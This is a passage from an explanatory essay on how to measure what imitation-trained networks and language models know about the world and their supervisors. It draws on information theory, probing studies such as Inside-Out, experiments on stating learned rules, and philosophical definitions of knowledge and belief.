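Flint then describes a go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. It also saves all the data from its many sensors to a hard drive. The drive contains more information about the track than a better go-kart would need to plan its turns, but none of that information affects the steering. Mutual information also doesn't increase when data is made more useful. If a program turns the recording into a map, the map can't contain more information about the track than the recording did.

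Philosophers have proposed different requirements for knowledge beyond information. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) discusses Fred Dretske's view that knowledge is belief based on information. Floridi's *Semantic information and the network theory of account* (2010) requires the information to belong to a network of questions and answers that correctly accounts for it. The hard drive would fail both requirements, since it has no beliefs and can't explain anything it has stored.

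Flint instead tries a test based on action, which involves "kidnapping" the agent. Suppose a right-hand bend is replaced with a left-hand one just as a go-kart enters it. A go-kart that has used its camera to plan a right turn will do worse than if it had approached the left-hand bend normally. The go-kart that bumps into walls will do equally well in both cases, with or without a hard drive. The drop in performance measures how much the go-kart relied on what it knew about the track.

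However, this test fails when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast and the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, but it seems wrong to deny that it contained knowledge. Counting possible use as well as actual use would include the map, but it would also include the go-kart's recording, which an engineer could use given enough time, unless the test limits how much work the user may do. Flint leaves the problem unsolved.

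We can apply both measures to a supervisor instead of a track. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between a supervisor that reads feature A and one that reads feature B. If A and B always coincide in training, the labels are the same either way, so they give the imitator 0 bits of information about which supervisor it had. An example where the features differ could supply the missing bit. But if the researcher chooses between the Clock and the Pizza, the two procedures for modular addition, no example can supply it as long as the supervisor gives only its chosen answers, because both procedures always choose the right one.

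Having the bit isn't enough for knowledge either. A nearest-neighbour classifier that stored the one decisive example would have it, much as the go-kart's hard drive has the shape of the track. Researchers could adapt the kidnapping test by switching supervisors after training. A classifier that had learned the two-feature rule would do badly if the new supervisor used the odd-number rule, which shows that its performance depends on the supervisor's answers. But switching between two supervisors that always agree would have no effect, so a test for knowledge of the procedure would need the classifier to predict something else that the procedure affects, such as the supervisor's intermediate results.

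### What an imitator has to remember

An imitator may need far less information about the world than a recorder collects. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest memory that can reproduce an expert's actions. In one task, a robot briefly sees which side of an object to grasp and which slot to put it in, then waits. With two equally likely options for each, it has to remember 2 bits during the wait, even though it needs neither to wait. After the grasp it needs only 1 bit, and after placing the object it needs none. If the robot were going to see the slot again before it had to place the object, it wouldn't have to remember the slot.

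The general rule resembles the Myhill–Nerode theorem for finite-state machines. Two histories can share a memory state if the expert acts the same way after both, and would still do so after any continuation that could follow both. A continuation possible after only one of them doesn't count, because its observations will reveal which history the robot has had.

Li and colleagues compared this minimum with what trained networks remembered in two further tasks. In the first, a robot arm probes an object that has one of up to 512 masses. The mass changes how the arm moves but never changes which action the expert chooses. In the other, a display shows a number from a range of up to 512. The expert's grasp depends on which quarter of the range the number is in, and the placement depends on which half. The quarter also determines the half, so 2 bits are enough. The team also trained networks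 to identify the mass or number through the same memory:

| | Hidden mass | Displayed number |
|---|---|---|
| Memory the imitator needs | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Memory successful imitators used | 0.00–0.10 bits | about 2 bits |
| Memory used when also trained to identify the quantity | 2.25 bits, rising to 8.71 | 4.82 bits, rising to 7.49 |

Identifying one of 512 equally likely masses takes 9 bits of information. With 512 masses, the ordinary imitator kept only 0.03 bits about the mass while grasping. Imitators completed the task in 91% to 99% of attempts across the different numbers of masses.

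The low figures partly reflect the training, which penalised the networks for using memory. In the mass task, the ordinary imitator's memory also had only 16 states, or 4 bits, so it couldn't have stored one of 512 masses. When there were only four masses, it had enough memory to store the mass but still didn't. Without a strong enough penalty, networks can retain more than they need. In the task with the grasp side and slot, some successful imitators still used 1.38 bits after the grasp, when 1 was enough. The calculated minimum doesn't depend on these details, and it shows that even a perfect imitator need not store the mass.

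The mass and the displayed number are facts about the world. The expert's rule, such as "grasp according to the quarter", has to be in the network's weights. Those weights stay the same from one attempt to the next, so the measured bits don't include the rule.

To study knowledge of the expert with this method, researchers would have to vary the expert. For example, the imitator could watch an expert follow one of 512 rules, then take over. It would have to remember only those differences between the rules that affect later actions. If all 512 rules led to the same actions, it would again need to remember 0 bits.

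### Ranking the right answers

A single answer can give a misleading picture of what a language model knows, because the model may give a different answer when someone rephrases the question or samples its output again. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare many possible answers. Their score for one question is

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

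where each pair consists of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Different wordings of the correct answer count separately. Suppose the question is who wrote *Emma*, and a model gives these made-up scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score from output | Score from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Austen | yes | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Charlotte Brontë | no | 0.30 | 0.80 |
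| Mary Shelley | no | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| George Eliot | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |

There are six pairs. The output scores rank "Jane Austen" above two wrong answers and "Austen" above one, so K = 3/6 = 0.5. The internal scores rank them above three and two, so K = 5/6, or about 0.83. Ranking the answers at random would also give 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model half knows the answer. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the team used only one wording to save computing time.

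Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. They tested three language models with about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The output scores included the probability of the answer and the probability that the model would call it true. The internal score came from a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the model's activity.

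The internal score was higher for all three models, with a relative gap that averaged 40% and was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. By Newell's definition, the model doesn't know these answers, because an observer who assumed it did would predict its behaviour badly.

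Some of the gap may come from the probe. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions, so it hadn't memorised the tested facts, but it could have learned a general pattern that the language model doesn't use, such as famous authors being more likely to be the right answer. The output scores had no such training, so training a similar classifier on the output probabilities would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could also train a probe on a network with random weights, as Jenner and colleagues did for chess, to see how well it does without the model's knowledge.

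A classifier that chooses between sampled answers is useful in practice even if it adds some knowledge of its own. When the team used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual answer. They estimate that it could have risen a further 40% if the model had sampled the answers that the probe would have ranked first.

We can also apply this score, K, to the chess network's forgotten puzzles, in which the policy output prefers a wrong move. If we compare only that move with the solution, K is 0 for the policy output in every puzzle. K averages 0.97 for the value output, which usually prefers the solution. Both outputs were trained as part of the network, so the gap doesn't depend on anything a new probe might add.

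All these scores measure knowledge of the correct answer. To measure knowledge of a supervisor, researchers would have to score the student against the supervisor's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If a teacher believes that Brontë wrote *Emma*, a student that can predict the teacher should rank "Brontë" first when asked what the teacher would say. Questions about intermediate steps would come closer to measuring knowledge of the supervisor's procedure. For example, researchers could ask a physician's student to rank the diagnoses that the physician might consider first.

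A probe is a bigger problem here because training it on the supervisor's answers makes it another imitator of the supervisor. Researchers would need to train the same kind of probe on a network that had never learned from this supervisor, and count only the difference between the two probes' results.

### Applying a rule and stating it

A language model can also answer questions about the rule it has learned. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, short texts in an invented language. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and four had other endings. The models then completed sentences with new nouns and explained how they chose the endings. Each model did this 15 times.

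The o3-mini model used "-ka" for 75.6% of the new plurals, almost the same as its share in the texts. It also named "-ka" as the regular ending in 10 of the 15 runs. GPT-4o used "-ka" 41.7% of the time but never named it as the regular ending. Tests like this can therefore measure the difference between applying a rule and stating it, though 15 runs are too few for precise estimates.

In a second experiment, the models had to judge whether new sentences followed an invented grammar. o3-mini rejected nearly all of them, including the correct ones. Its explanation in many runs was that it was checking for exact matches with the sentences it had seen. That explanation fits its mistakes, which makes it more believable, but a plausible explanation could still have little to do with how a model reached its answers.

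Ma and Xu's method could test a model's knowledge of its supervisor if researchers asked the model separately how the supervisor decides and how the model itself decides. They could check its answer about the supervisor against the supervisor's known rule, and its answer about itself by intervening inside the model. A model might describe column addition correctly while adding numbers by some other method.

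When the supervisor is a human expert, there may be no known rule for comparison. Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, suggests modelling the expert's values and conflicts as well as the expert's actions:

A = h(g(f(C, I)))

C stands for the constraints of a situation and I for the expert's commitments, such as efficiency or craftsmanship. The function f turns these into tensions between commitments, g resolves the tensions into stable values, and h turns those into an action, A. Yuan concludes that behaviour alone is not enough to reconstruct how an expert thinks, because it is only the last step.

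Coming last isn't a sufficient reason, since an attacker can recover a small network's weights from its final outputs. The argument also depends on Yuan's claim that different reasoning can lead to similar actions. Suppose two furniture makers refuse to use a cheap glue, one because it weakens with age and the other because it leaves a visible mark. An imitator can copy their refusals without learning either reason. The two makers should act differently on a job where the glue would be out of sight, so the equation becomes easier to test once researchers know which reasons to compare.

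### Standards for knowledge and belief

Philosophers usually want more from knowledge than a correct answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five definitions into conditions for language models:

- *True belief.* The statement is true and the model believes it, along with everything that follows from it. The model believes nothing that contradicts it.
- *Justified true belief.* The model believes a true statement, and there is an interpretable reason for the belief.
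- *Knowledge as a basic concept.* The statement is in the model's store of knowledge. On this view, belief and justification don't explain knowledge, because knowledge is the more basic idea.
- *Intellectual virtue.* The model believes a true statement only because its processing aims at the truth.
- *Useful prediction.* The belief is probably true and leads to other relevant beliefs that are probably true.

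Most tests of language models check much less than this. Researchers typically ask a model to complete "The capital of Germany is" and count "Berlin" as knowledge, although the same model may answer "Hamburg" when someone rewords the sentence. Tests of edited models sometimes go further. For example, after changing which football team a model gives for Lionel Messi, researchers also check its answers about his league and country of residence. Fierro and colleagues note that this follows the definition based on useful prediction.

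Each definition has difficulties. Nobody can check everything that follows from a statement, which is also a problem for Newell's account. Researchers have found components that seem to store facts, but Fierro and colleagues wrote that nobody had identified a separate store of knowledge. It is unclear what would count as intellectual virtue in a network, though separating recall from guessing might be a start.

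A justified belief can be true by luck. In an example that Fierro and colleagues repeat, a man sees a dog that looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog. An imitator that uses feature B when the supervisor uses feature A is right by the same kind of luck.

For knowledge of a supervisor, the statement might be "this applicant was refused because of her age". To predict usefully, the imitator would then have to change its answer if only her age changed, and keep it if only an irrelevant fact changed. The dedicated test sets for the welfare networks check this. But passing them would not show whether the imitator considered her age before her savings, as the supervisor might.

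The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four requirements in 2024 for treating part of a language model's activity as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can try these on the taxi network trained on random walks, and on its representation of where the taxi is:

- *Accuracy.* The representation should usually be correct, and it was for almost every intersection.
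- *Coherence.* Related representations should fit together. After a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection usually grew most.
- *Uniformity.* The representation should work across different kinds of cases. It became less reliable on long rides that were still far from their destination.
- *Use.* The network should rely on the representation. When researchers swapped one intersection's pattern for another's, its next turn usually changed to match.

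This makes a good case that the network has beliefs about the taxi's position, though the case is somewhat weak on uniformity. However, these beliefs are about Manhattan. To have a belief about the supervisor, the network would need activity that represents how the supervisor chose its turns, which it did at random. The network's "goal compass" also meets the use requirement, but it represents the direction of the destination, not anything about the supervisor.
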